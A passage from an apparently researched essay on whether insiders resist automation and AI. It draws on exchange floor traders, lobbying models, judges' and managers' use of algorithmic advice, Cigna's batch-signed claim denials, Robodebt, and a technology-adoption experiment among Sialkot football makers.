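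A newspaper opinion column written mid-crisis is weak evidence about motives. Records of how locals and banks voted would be better, because LIFFE's 215 members wanted different things. A local would lose his livelihood if the floor closed, while a bank could trade through whichever exchange was cheaper. The veto let members keep screen trading out of their own exchange, but it could not stop a member bank from sending its orders to Frankfurt. In 1998 a manager at Chase Manhattan told The Independent that the bank might move another large contract there.

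After that the members gave way quickly. In March 1998 LIFFE planned an electronic system to run alongside the floor, and in May its spokesperson still said that no such system could handle the more complex contracts on short-term interest rates. Within about two years LIFFE had moved all its financial futures and options to screens, and floor trading in financial options ended on 28 April 2000, according to Mondo Visione's *LIFFE'S Financial Options To Trade Exclusively On LIFFE CONNECT™* (1999). LIFFE survived, and in 1999 it captured more than 90% of trading in the main interest-rate future for the new euro, but it never regained trading in the Bund.

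The veto depended on the traders being the owners, because outside investors had no livelihood on the floor to defend. In 1998 the board proposed separating shares from trading permits, and in November 2000 shareholders let outside investors take 29.4% of the company, according to Blackstone's *LIFFE Shareholders Vote to Support Board's Strategic Vision*.

The European exchange group Euronext bought LIFFE in 2001 for £555m. Blackstone's *LIFFE Board Recommends Euronext Deal to Its Shareholders* records that the offer was 112% above the earlier share price and that Euronext adopted LIFFE's electronic system for all its derivatives business. The owners were therefore paid partly for the kind of system that many of them had resisted. The price of an "A" share had fallen from more than £100,000 early in 1998 to £50,000 or less a few months later, and traders who sold at the lower price missed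 the recovery.

### The New York specialists

Floor traders at the New York Stock Exchange lasted longer because the rules sheltered them from rivals. The exchange assigned each stock to one specialist, who ran the auction, published the best available prices and traded with his firm's money when buyers and sellers did not match. People on the floor also had the valuable advantage of seeing what outsiders wanted to do before deciding whether to trade with them.

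Two rules helped the New York Stock Exchange keep business after electronic rivals appeared. Rule 390 limited how freely the exchange's member firms could trade many of its stocks off an exchange, until the exchange dropped it in 2000. A national rule also prevented competing markets from filling an order at a worse price than the one displayed in New York. That protected investors, but it covered even prices that a specialist had to honour by hand, so an electronic market that could fill an order in a fraction of a second might have to send it to New York and wait.

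In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Regulation NMS, which protected a displayed price only if customers could trade at it immediately and automatically. Specialists who handled orders by hand could no longer delay trades on rival markets, and the New York Stock Exchange had to automate if it wanted its prices to stay protected. Clara Furse, then head of the London Stock Exchange, argued that American regulators had stepped in because the New York exchange and Nasdaq had stayed "beholden to their members" for so long, as WatersTechnology's *Dear Clara and Joe* reports.

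The specialists had already lost part of their work during 2003, when software took over publishing the best prices. At the end of 2006 the exchange introduced its Hybrid Market, which cut the time needed to fill an ordinary order from ten seconds to less than one, according to Hendershott and Moulton (2011), in *Automation, speed, and stock market quality*. Automatic trading, which had required a special code, became the default. The specialists kept their title, but the human auction took over only when prices moved sharply. Just after the launch, automatic trading was available 98.9% of the time.

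Automation did not make every trade cheaper. Hendershott found in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity* that the 2003 change narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for large companies' shares. The Hybrid Market widened that gap. Customers may have valued speed enough to accept the extra cost, but the specialists' defenders could fairly say that investors had lost something.

The members were also paid. In 2005 they voted to merge with Archipelago, an electronic exchange, and in 2006 seat owners received cash and shares in the new listed company. The payment went to the seat's owners even if they had leased it to someone else. As in London, shareholders who mostly did not work on the floor replaced owners who did.

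### How long insiders held out

The London floor kept most of the Bund business for more than seven years after the Frankfurt exchange opened, then lost nearly all that remained in about seven months. An observer in 1995 could reasonably have concluded that floor and screen trading would coexist. English guilds declined more slowly, over a century or more, probably because cloth buyers do not care where other people buy their cloth.

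Most work that AI might take over resembles the cloth trade in this respect. A patient gains little from using the same doctor as everyone else, so a hospital that refuses to delegate could lose patients slowly. This would change if automated companies preferred to deal with one another, as in the scenario by Critch and Russell that Kulveit and colleagues cite. Each company that automated would then give its suppliers and customers another reason to automate, and an industry that had resisted for years could give way as suddenly as the London trading floor did.

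Chicago's traders avoided London's defeat. In 1998, after Frankfurt had taken 83% of the Bund market, the two big Chicago exchanges continued to "cling to open-outcry trading", according to InvestmentNews' *PITS ARE NOW THE PITS*. When the Frankfurt exchange, by then called Eurex, opened an American branch, the Chicago Board of Trade switched to a new electronic platform and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange promoted its own more heavily. WatersTechnology's *Eurex US Loses First Round* reports that most observers thought the Board of Trade had won the first round. The exchanges kept their customers by expanding the electronic trading that floor traders had resisted. In 2010, a fund manager left an algorithm to sell 75,000 share-index futures in Chicago (MacKenzie 2015).

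In all these exchanges, machines at first took over only the matching of buyers with sellers, while people at screens still decided what to buy. The cases show how insiders lost a profitable position, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the same people would have given up control of investment decisions.

### Lobbies in 23 countries

Comin and Hobijn (2006) tried to measure how much resistance slows technology in general, which histories of single exchanges cannot show. They used data on 20 technologies, from steamships to mobile phones, in 23 leading industrial economies over about two centuries.

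They had no records of lobbying, so they inferred it. In their model, producers of an old technology pay politicians to burden the new one with regulation. This works only if the new technology is not too much better. Customers adopt it despite the regulation if

d ≥ (1 + t)^α

where d is the new technology's productivity relative to the old, t is the proportion by which regulation raises its costs, and α measures how strongly output responds to extra input. If regulation adds half to the cost and α is 0.5, a technology that is 23% more productive gets through, while one that is 20% more productive does not.

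Comin and Hobijn therefore separated technologies that had a close predecessor from those that were far superior to anything before them. The telephone, which replaced the telegraph, belonged to the first group. The telegraph belonged to the second, because it cut the time for sending a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes. They used four features of a country's government to estimate how easily a lobby could obtain protection: how democratic it was, whether the military ruled, how effective the courts were and how much freedom the legislature had. If lobbying matters, these features should affect the spread of the telephone more than that of the telegraph.

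All four did, in the expected direction. After allowing for the technology and the date, the estimated effect of lobbying equals about half of the variation in how far technologies with a close predecessor had spread. That is a very large effect, given that nobody observed the lobbying directly.

The size of the effect is doubtful for several reasons. Comin and Hobijn measured the courts' effectiveness between 1980 and 1983 and applied that score to the whole period, and the result based on it disappears in some of their checks. When they used only changes within countries over time, the effects of democracy and military rule fell by about half and, with the main grouping of technologies, could no longer be distinguished from zero. The result for the legislature held up. They also had to judge which technologies had close predecessors, and they call their productivity estimates very noisy.

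Military rule could produce the same pattern without any lobbying. Comin and Hobijn point to Japan between 1932 and 1945, where domestic producers lobbied for limits on foreign investment and telephones spread slowly. But a government preparing for war may also divert materials from civilian telephones and cars, which both count as technologies with a close predecessor. Data on which industries lobbied, and what they got, would help distinguish the two explanations.

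If the model is right, incumbents can hold back AI most effectively while it is only slightly better than they are. A licensing rule that protects a profession from a system 10% more productive may be useless against one ten times more productive. Guilds could sometimes avoid this limit because their governments banned a machine outright instead of making it more expensive.

### What the records leave out

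Comin and Hobijn chose major technologies, which by definition eventually spread. Their model also assumes that barriers only delay a new technology. The study can therefore estimate how long a delay lasted, but its data would not include a technology that incumbents stopped for good.

The histories also leave out rivals who were deterred before they started, which makes insiders look weaker than they were. We know about the ribbon loom because people built it elsewhere after its inventor's death. An apprentice who thought of a better loom but kept quiet because he knew what his guild would do would have left nothing for a historian to find. LIFFE is famous because its members lost, and an exchange whose members quietly discouraged every potential rival would have attracted no such attention.

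The records can also mislead in the other direction, making guilds look more hostile to machines than they usually were, because a council's ban on a lathe produced an edict while a master's purchase of one may have left only a receipt. To avoid both biases, a researcher could start with a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every machine in a patent register, and follow each one. For AI, the equivalent would be a company's record of every system suppliers offered it, including those a manager rejected before they reached the board.

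## Field data: who decides once an algorithm gives advice

Some courts and companies already record both what the software recommended and what the judge or manager decided. Someone with real authority should sometimes depart from the advice, while someone with only formal authority will agree almost every time. As with the shop manager and her rotas, agreement alone doesn't show which kind of authority a person has, so it helps to know how long she spent on each decision and what consequences she would have faced for disagreeing.

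Most of the good data comes from before 2025 and concerns simple software, often a checklist that adds up points. People may treat advice that is slightly better than their own judgement differently from advice that is far better, so these results are a weak guide to how they will treat current AI.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In the 1990s Virginia lengthened sentences for violent offenders and needed prison space for them. Its legislature set a goal of keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and a new sentencing commission designed a risk score to pick them. From July 2002, courts across the state used the score in drug, theft and fraud cases. It adds points for age, sex, employment, earlier convictions and a few other facts. If the total is low enough, the judge's cover sheet has a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which means probation or a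 shorter time in jail. A judge can ignore the recommendation without giving a reason, because the ordinary sentence still complies with the guidelines.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders who scored just below the cutoff for a diversion recommendation with otherwise very similar offenders who scored just above it. Those recommended for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score therefore influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

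The reform achieved little of what its designers wanted. The share of nonviolent offenders who were incarcerated stayed the same, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

Much of the disagreement was about age. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises their risk score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, young offenders' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders', but it rose by only 4. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that these systematic departures suggest judges were pursuing other objectives.

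This is real authority, but it doesn't look like an elite defending its position. The score predicted only reoffending, whereas a judge also has to consider how much an offender is to blame. Judges protecting their own power would have had no particular reason to depart from the score mainly for young offenders. Their declining interest in the score may mean only that it gave them little information, since even a model that Stevenson and Doleac built explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Prosecutors were also partly responsible for the departures, because most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas and the plea agreement often fixes the sentence.

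### Bail decisions

Bail decisions are easier to interpret because the law gives judges a single aim, which is to release most defendants while keeping down the number who miss court or get arrested again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Each judge received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain.

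The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. To find out whether the overrides helped, Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random and some judges released nearly everyone, so the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges shows roughly how those detained by strict judges would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge did not look worse merely for being more lenient.

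On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct (missed hearings or arrests) among people released by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The 10% who beat the algorithm apparently did so by making good use of facts it did not have. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

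In Aghion and Tirole's model, a decision-maker who knows less than her adviser accepts the advice. Most of these judges predicted less accurately than the algorithm but overruled it anyway, probably because, like Meehl's psychologists, they seldom found out whom they had misjudged. Overconfidence can therefore let people keep real authority for a time, but it also gives a legislature a good argument for taking it away.

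### Advice as protection

People may blame a judge if a defendant she releases commits a violent crime, but few notice if she detains someone who would have caused no trouble. An algorithm's recommendation changes this, because she can say afterwards that she followed it.

McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations in Kentucky changed judges' decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same, so the judges were not just responding to new information. The economist Albright found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This fits the idea that recommendations reduce a judge's liability for mistakes.

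The fear of blame can also make judges harsher. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to their usual habits soon after. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often did little for the public.

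These judges gained protection by deferring to an algorithm, and they kept their posts and their right to disagree. The brake hypothesis, by contrast, tends to assume that powerful people lose something by deferring to a machine. A chief executive facing a risky acquisition might also value an AI system's recommendation for the protection it offers.

### Managers and a hiring test

Managers have less protection than judges, because the employer that gives them discretion can take it back. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could see the rating. The companies encouraged managers to use it but let them hire whomever they preferred.

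Introducing the test increased the time new workers stayed by about 25%. This mattered to the companies because the median worker left after 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues then looked at 445 managers who hired about 91,000 people with the test available. They counted an exception each time a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. If a manager fills two posts from five green and five yellow applicants and picks one of each, she has chosen one yellow over four greens, which makes four exceptions. Hiring two yellows would have made ten, the most possible, so her exception rate is 40%. The average rate across groups of applicants was 22%.

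Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, with stays 6–7% shorter for a one-standard-deviation increase in a manager's exception rate. Where the data included output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that exceptions raised it, so these managers do not appear to have been spotting unusually productive workers whom the test had missed. Greens whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them.

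The main weakness is that the data does not include job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down, a manager who then hired a yellow one would seem to have overruled the test. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues restricted the data to groups with at least as many green applicants as posts, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The study also helps estimate the penalty for refusing to follow the software, which is missing from Kulveit and colleagues' forecast. A company whose managers made few exceptions (at the 10th percentile) would keep new workers about 15% longer than one whose managers made many (at the 90th). That difference would cost money but probably would not put a company out of business. In this case, the employer can reduce the loss by limiting the number of exceptions managers make.

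In a 2025 study of a system closer to current AI, the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel worked with a recruitment firm that assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters still made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer and 17% more likely to be in the job after a month, although professional recruiters had predicted worse results. The recruiters making the decisions gave more weight to a separate standardised test when the AI had done the interview, so they were not simply accepting what it gave them. But they no longer controlled which questions applicants answered, so they had lost control of part of the information behind each decision.

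### Doctors who sign denials

In many American states, a doctor must review a claim before a health insurer can reject it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna met this requirement with almost no review. Software called PxDx compared the patient's diagnosis with the conditions for which Cigna would cover the test or treatment. If the diagnosis was not among them, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

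According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000, which would have taken about 40 hours at that speed. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken her about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work, so she could not have exercised real authority over that many decisions even if she wanted to, and neither could any other doctor.

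The arrangement saved money because the doctors did so little. Alan Muney, who led the team that developed PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. Before PxDx, it was often cheaper for Cigna to pay a small bill than to review it. When the company considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, its officials estimated this would produce 17,800 extra denials and save $2.4 million a year. In one document, Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so few of a doctor's mistaken denials would be challenged.

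Cigna disputes much of this. In a July reply, Cigna (2023) called PxDx a simple process for paying doctors faster. It said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures, involves no algorithm or AI, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it handles. It also said that medical directors review the rest and have no incentive to deny them. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company said that doctors review these claims individually and receive no more than 50 at a time.

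The figures from the two sides are compatible. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims that PxDx handled, it handled about five million in those two months and approved the other 4.7 million. These figures don't show how carefully doctors looked at the 300,000, and Cigna's published reply gives no figure for the time they spent. Cigna is right that matching codes is very different from modern AI, but the case still shows what can happen to a legal requirement for human review when the employer sets the reviewers' pace.

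Patients sued, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed part of the case to continue. The judge, who had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, reasoned that the software had denied the claims, because doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each could not even oversee it. But he also found no real dispute that PxDx had never handled the claims of three of the patients. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that patients often cannot prove that an algorithm was involved. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows that they were still questioning witnesses in August 2026 and proposed deadlines running into 2027, so no court has yet established what the doctors did.

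*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports the account of Debby Day, a doctor who worked for Cigna for almost 15 years. She said she kept finding errors in files that nurses had prepared, such as the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the file and avoided an almost certain denial. By her account, her managers told her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. This is one former employee's story, and it concerns ordinary reviews rather than PxDx, but it suggests that the doctors who signed quickly may have done so because careful work was bad for their careers.

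A class action against UnitedHealthcare makes a similar complaint about software closer to modern AI. Payerchin's *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* reported in November 2023 that the suit accused the company of using a flawed AI program to deny care to older patients. UnitedHealthcare replied that the program does not make coverage decisions. The allegations and the denial add little to the Cigna evidence until a court has examined them.

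### Robodebt

Australia's government removed most of the human review from Robodebt, its scheme from 2015 to 2019 to find people who had been overpaid welfare. The software divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported to the welfare agency.

Averaging goes wrong whenever income is uneven. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. The average makes it look as though she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she correctly reported earning nothing. The agency would then send her a debt notice, and she would have to find old payslips to disprove it.

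Officials had previously checked such mismatches by hand, which limited how many they could pursue. Under the new scheme, the agency sent most notices without an official examining the case. Staff who dealt with the people affected could see the problem. One compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, took her concerns to the head of the department, but the scheme went on. A tribunal member ruled in 2017 that averaging did not prove a debt, but the government continued the scheme without appealing the ruling.

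Ministers defended the scheme for years as a proper way to recover public money. Earlier governments had also used averaging, as ministers pointed out, but they had used it less and with more checking. The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt based on averaging was invalid, and in 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been unfair and illegal, and that government lawyers had raised doubts before it began. Scott Morrison, the minister responsible at the start and later prime minister, rejected the commission's findings against him.

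Senior officials had the power to stop Robodebt, but the scheme did not threaten their posts, and they had already told the government to expect savings from it. The junior staff who objected had no veto.

### A formula for interest rates

The leaders of the US Federal Reserve, the American central bank, did resist when members of Congress tried to tie them to a formula. The best-known version, which the economist John Taylor published in 1993, is

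interest rate = 2 + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) + ½ × output gap

where every term is a percentage and the output gap is how far the economy is producing above its normal capacity. With inflation at 3% and no output gap, the formula gives a rate of 5.5%.

Bills in 2014 and 2015 would have required the Federal Reserve to announce its own formula, explain how it differed from Taylor's and face a review by congressional auditors if it departed from the announced formula. Janet Yellen, then the Federal Reserve's chair, told Congress that committing to a mathematical rule would be a "grave mistake". She argued that no simple formula could deal with conditions like those after the 2008 financial crisis. The House of Representatives passed versions of the bill in 2015 and 2017, but the Senate never did.

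Her objection had merit. During the crisis, Taylor's formula could give a rate below zero, which the Federal Reserve had no ordinary means of setting. Many economists with no position to protect agreed with her. But the 2015 bill let the Federal Reserve choose the formula and depart from it when conditions changed, so its leaders stood to lose mostly their freedom from outside review. Their opposition is consistent with a wish to protect their authority, but also with a sincere belief that politicians make monetary policy worse.

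Since 2017 the Federal Reserve has published in its reports to Congress the rates that several such formulas would give. This suggests that its leaders were willing to look at the formulas, and to let the public see them, as long as nobody could hold them to the results. They also had two advantages that few company directors share: changing their powers takes an act of Congress, and no rival central bank can take their customers.

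### Prediction markets inside companies

An internal prediction market lets employees trade contracts that pay out if a certain event happens, such as a product shipping on time. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 20 cents, the traders together put the chance at about 20%. Companies including Hewlett-Packard, Google and Ford have tried such markets. Kay-Yut Chen and Charles Plott reported in 2002 that Hewlett-Packard's market beat the official sales forecast in six of eight cases. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz found in 2015 that the average squared error of forecasts from Ford's market was about 25% lower than that of its experts' forecasts.

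Few companies have made prediction markets a regular part of important decisions. Robin Hanson, an economist who has promoted them since the 1980s, thinks they threaten managers' status. A manager who misses a promised deadline can usually say that nobody could have known, but not if the company's website had shown a price of 20 cents for months. A market also takes no account of rank, and it may show that the people at the top forecast no better than everyone else.

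The more mundane explanation is that the markets were not worth the trouble. A company needs enough employees who will trade, a question precise enough to settle and someone to run the market. The gain may also be smaller than it sounds. A 25% cut in squared error reduces the size of a typical error by only about 13%, because the square root of 0.75 is about 0.87. If sales forecasts are usually wrong by 10,000 cars, the market's would be wrong by about 8,700, and managers might plan the same production either way. They also can't tell from a price what caused a problem or how to fix it.

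Both explanations predict that most markets will disappear, so their disappearance does not help us choose between them. If Hanson's explanation is right, managers should tolerate markets on outside events, like a competitor's sales, and close those on their own projects even when trading is busy. If cost is the problem, managers should close the markets where few people trade. Nobody appears to have compared closures this way. Small gains and thin trading are probably enough to explain most of the failures, but status would better explain why a company closed a busy, accurate market on its own deadlines.

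AI makes a better test possible because a company can now ask an AI system for the chance that a project will finish on time, at almost no cost and without recruiting traders. If executives still avoid getting such forecasts on the record, they can no longer reasonably blame the expense.

### Who overrides and who signs

| People who decided | Who introduced the software or rule | Time for each decision | What they did |
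|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia judges | Legislature and sentencing commission | Not recorded | Followed fewer than half of the recommendations to divert |
| Bail judges | Their jurisdiction | Usually under five minutes at the hearing | Overrode 18% of recommendations |
| Hiring managers | Their employers | Not recorded | Made 22% of the possible exceptions |
| Cigna doctors | Company executives | 1.2 seconds, as reported | Signed denials in batches |
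| Robodebt staff | Ministers and senior officials | Often none | Applied debts that the software calculated |
| Federal Reserve leaders | Members of Congress, who failed to pass it | Weeks between meetings | Opposed the rule |

Seniority explains less than one might expect about who overrides an algorithm. Cigna's reviewers were experienced doctors with the title of medical director, and one had held it for over 30 years. They reportedly did not override the software, while the hiring managers did, even though they were recruiters in much less prestigious posts.

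Who chose a system also matters little once it is in place. Neither the judges nor the recruiters had chosen theirs. Who chooses matters more before then, because the Federal Reserve's leaders could fight a formula that Congress had not yet imposed, while a Cigna doctor inherited a process that had been running for years.

Personal liability can make people more or less likely to follow an algorithm's advice. They seem to follow it when disagreeing would get them into trouble. Bail judges deferred to the software when it protected them from blame. A Cigna doctor had little to fear from a wrongful denial if 95% of patients never appealed, but by Day's account a slow doctor could lose her job.

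Caseload separates the two patterns best, although people seem to need little time to exercise real authority. Bail hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges usually made up their minds beforehand from the written report. That was enough time to disagree with the algorithm, though most judges did so badly, whereas a doctor with 1.2 seconds per case cannot find a reason to disagree.

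Cigna also set its doctors' caseload and tracked their speed, and it gained when they agreed with the software. Nobody who wanted Virginia's judges to follow the risk score had such control over them. A judge or board that controls its own timetable may therefore keep real authority much longer than an employed professional whose manager counts her decisions.

These are only six cases, and none is a random sample. Economists can measure the effect of overrides only where people override fairly often, while journalists hear from unhappy employees about doctors who sign without reading. We therefore can't say which pattern is more common. The bail court would be a good place to test how much caseload matters, since it runs day and night and assigns judges to cases more or less at random within each shift. If the same judges override less when a shift is unusually busy, lack of time is reducing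 their authority.

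## Experiments on the people who must approve a technology

The judges, recruiters and insurance doctors had not chosen the software they used, but the brake hypothesis is mostly about the earlier stage, when someone has to approve it. Refusals at that stage seldom leave a record. Researchers can still study them by offering many organisations the same technology, changing the incentives for a random group, and recording which organisations accept.

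Two experiments come close to testing the hypothesis, though neither involved asking anyone to give up a decision to a machine. In one, football makers in Pakistan received a better cutting tool and were followed for more than two years. In the other, British and American managers watched short videos about AI and answered questions about their plans.

### A better way to cut pentagons

Factories in the Pakistani city of Sialkot make about 30 million footballs a year. The usual ball has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, which a skilled cutter stamps out of sheets of artificial leather with a press and a metal die. Unlike hexagons, pentagons leave gaps when packed together, so even experienced cutters wasted 20–24% of each pentagon sheet. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, designed a die that packs the pentagons more tightly, after one of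 them noticed the pattern in a YouTube video of a Chinese factory. The new die raised the yield from about 250 pentagons per sheet to about 275.

The die cut a firm's total costs by about 1%, in an industry where profit margins average 8%. The median firm could have saved about $413 a month and recovered the cost of switching in about six weeks.

In May 2012 Atkin and colleagues divided 132 firms at random into three groups. They gave the die to 35 firms and $300, the value of the die, to another 18, in case a shortage of cash was the obstacle. The other 79 got nothing. After 15 months, only five of the 35 firms with a free die had made more than 1,000 balls with it. One firm that had received nothing had also adopted it, and none of the firms that had received cash had. (The threshold of 1,000 balls kept out firms that had tried the die but never used it for a customer's order.)

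The most common reason owners gave Atkin and colleagues for not adopting the die was that their employees resisted it. More than 90% of the firms paid cutters by the piece, and the new die slowed the cutters down, at least at first. On a deliberately cautious estimate, cutting pentagons took twice as long. Pentagons account for about a third of cutting time, so a job that used to take three hours would take four, and a cutter's hourly earnings would fall by a quarter. The owner kept all the savings on leather. One of the largest firms in the city, which paid its cutters a monthly salary plus a bonus, bought 40 of the dies with its own money.

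According to J-PAL's summary of the study, *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, some employees told owners that the die did not reduce costs. The owners had the formal authority to adopt it but relied for information on employees who expected to lose from it. Like the uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model, they mostly went along with what they heard.

An owner could have solved the problem cheaply by paying cutters for the extra time. Cutters' wages were about half a percent of total costs, so this would have added about 0.15% to costs, while the die saved about 1% in materials. Most owners did not change the piece rate. Atkin and colleagues could not tell whether these owners had not thought of it or had found it too much trouble for the gain.

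### A month's pay

In September 2013 Atkin and colleagues ran a second experiment on the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. They reminded 16 of the firms about its benefits and offered another demonstration. The other 15 got the same reminder and an explanation of why their workers might be resisting. One cutter and one printer in each of these 15 firms could also earn a bonus of roughly a month's pay ($150 for the cutter and $120 for the printer) by showing the owner that they could use the die.

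Each group had 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 offered the bonus adopted it, and none of the others did. If the offer had made no difference and the same five firms would have adopted anyway, the chance of all five being in the bonus group would have been about 2%. The result is probably not luck, but the size of the effect is uncertain with so few firms.

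The reason the offer worked is less clear. Both groups got the reminder, so it alone cannot explain the difference, but only one group heard about the conflict between owners and cutters. To earn the bonus, the cutter also had to use the die in front of the owner, who could then see for himself how well it worked. That would have weakened the cutter's control over what the owner knew, whether or not the cutter cared about the money.

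The cutters had no formal power, yet they held up a profitable technology for more than a year, which is encouraging for the brake hypothesis. They did not need to organise, because nearly all their employers paid them in the same way, which gave cutters in separate factories the same reason to resist. Senior managers with similar contracts might likewise resist AI in many companies at once, even if those companies shared no directors.

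Sialkot's firms sell almost all their footballs abroad, in markets that appear to be quite competitive, yet the adopters' 1% cost advantage did not force the other firms to adopt the technology within 15 months. One would expect this if the likelihood of competition displacing a firm depends on the size of its rivals' advantage.

It is discouraging that the two bonuses together cost only $270, less than the median firm would save in a month. The cutters kept their jobs and faced a mostly temporary slowdown, so a head of pricing who expected to lose her post permanently would want far more than a month's pay. But her employer may also be able to offer far more. It may also need her cooperation only until its AI pricing system is running, whereas a football factory needs its cutters to work the die every day.

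### Two minutes about AI and jobs

Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, tested managers' attitudes to AI directly. On 24 and 25 November 2025, they surveyed about 2,000 people in the United States and Britain who supervised at least one employee. Each watched one of three videos, which a computer chose at random:

- The neutral video listed AI companies and their products.
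- The productivity video described studies in which AI helped people work faster, such as one where programmers finished tasks 56% faster.
- The job-loss video described research on automation and falling employment among young workers. It also included a forecast from Ford's chief executive that AI would replace over half of American white-collar jobs.

The managers then answered questions about their plans for AI and staffing, and Merritt and colleagues combined the answers into scores. The job-loss video lowered managers' intention to adopt AI by 0.43 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's scores vary), their willingness to argue for it at work by 0.46, and their staffing plans by 0.21. About two-thirds of the managers who saw this video scored below the neutral group's average on AI adoption, compared with the half expected if the video had no effect. For staffing plans,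 58% scored below the neutral group's average.

The answers to single questions give a better idea of what changed:

| What managers said | After the neutral video | After the job-loss video |
|---|---|---|
| Would argue for expanding AI use | 69% | 51% |
| Would argue for reducing AI use | 17% | 25% |
| Very or extremely likely to speed up AI use | 46% | 32% |
| Very or extremely likely to begin using new AI | 44% | 31% |
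| Very or extremely likely to halt or avoid new AI | 7% | 11% |
| Would add staff in their team's most common occupation | 50% | 43% |

This is a large change for a two-minute video. The managers became less enthusiastic about AI, but about half would still have argued for more of it, and only about one in nine was likely to stop adopting it.

The productivity video had little effect on average. It raised managers' willingness to argue for AI by 0.11 standard deviations, but this result was not statistically significant in a smaller sample with fuller data on each manager. Most managers liked AI before they watched anything. About 70% expected their teams to use more of it over the next year, and fewer than 3% expected any reduction. The video had a larger effect on managers whose teams did not use AI every day, raising their willingness to argue for AI by 0.20 standard deviations.

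Some managers may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The job-loss video ended with a warning that adopting AI "could displace certain roles within your team", and was followed by a question about its main message. But the productivity video ended with an equally pointed pitch for adoption, and hardly any managers changed their answers. A wish to please is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although managers who already favoured adoption had less room to shift further towards it.

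### Whose position was at risk

The study is good evidence for the brake if managers were protecting their own authority, but the video was about workers losing their jobs. It did not mention managers losing the right to make decisions, which is the threat in Narayandas and Zhang's theory of self-disruptive technologies. Managers also do white-collar work, so some may have worried about their own jobs, but the study cannot separate that worry from concern for their staff.

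The answers on staffing do not fit either motive neatly. The job-loss video made managers more cautious about both adopting AI and hiring, whereas a manager who wanted to protect her team from AI might refuse the software and keep hiring. The video did not change managers' willingness to argue for hiring or against layoffs. Merritt and colleagues suggest that a general sense of uncertainty might explain this. They also found that the video made managers see fewer benefits and more risks in AI, and these changes in belief could account for about 70% of the fall in adoption plans. That estimate relies on comparing managers with different beliefs, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison between videos.

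The managers with the most control over technology matter most here because they can refuse to adopt it. They were slightly more favourable to AI than other managers, although one would expect the opposite if authority gave people a reason to fear it. The relationship is weak, though, and may reflect the kind of authority the survey measured, since a manager who chooses her team's software can pick tools that don't affect her own role. The job-loss video affected managers whose teams made their own technology decisions at least as much as it affected other managers.

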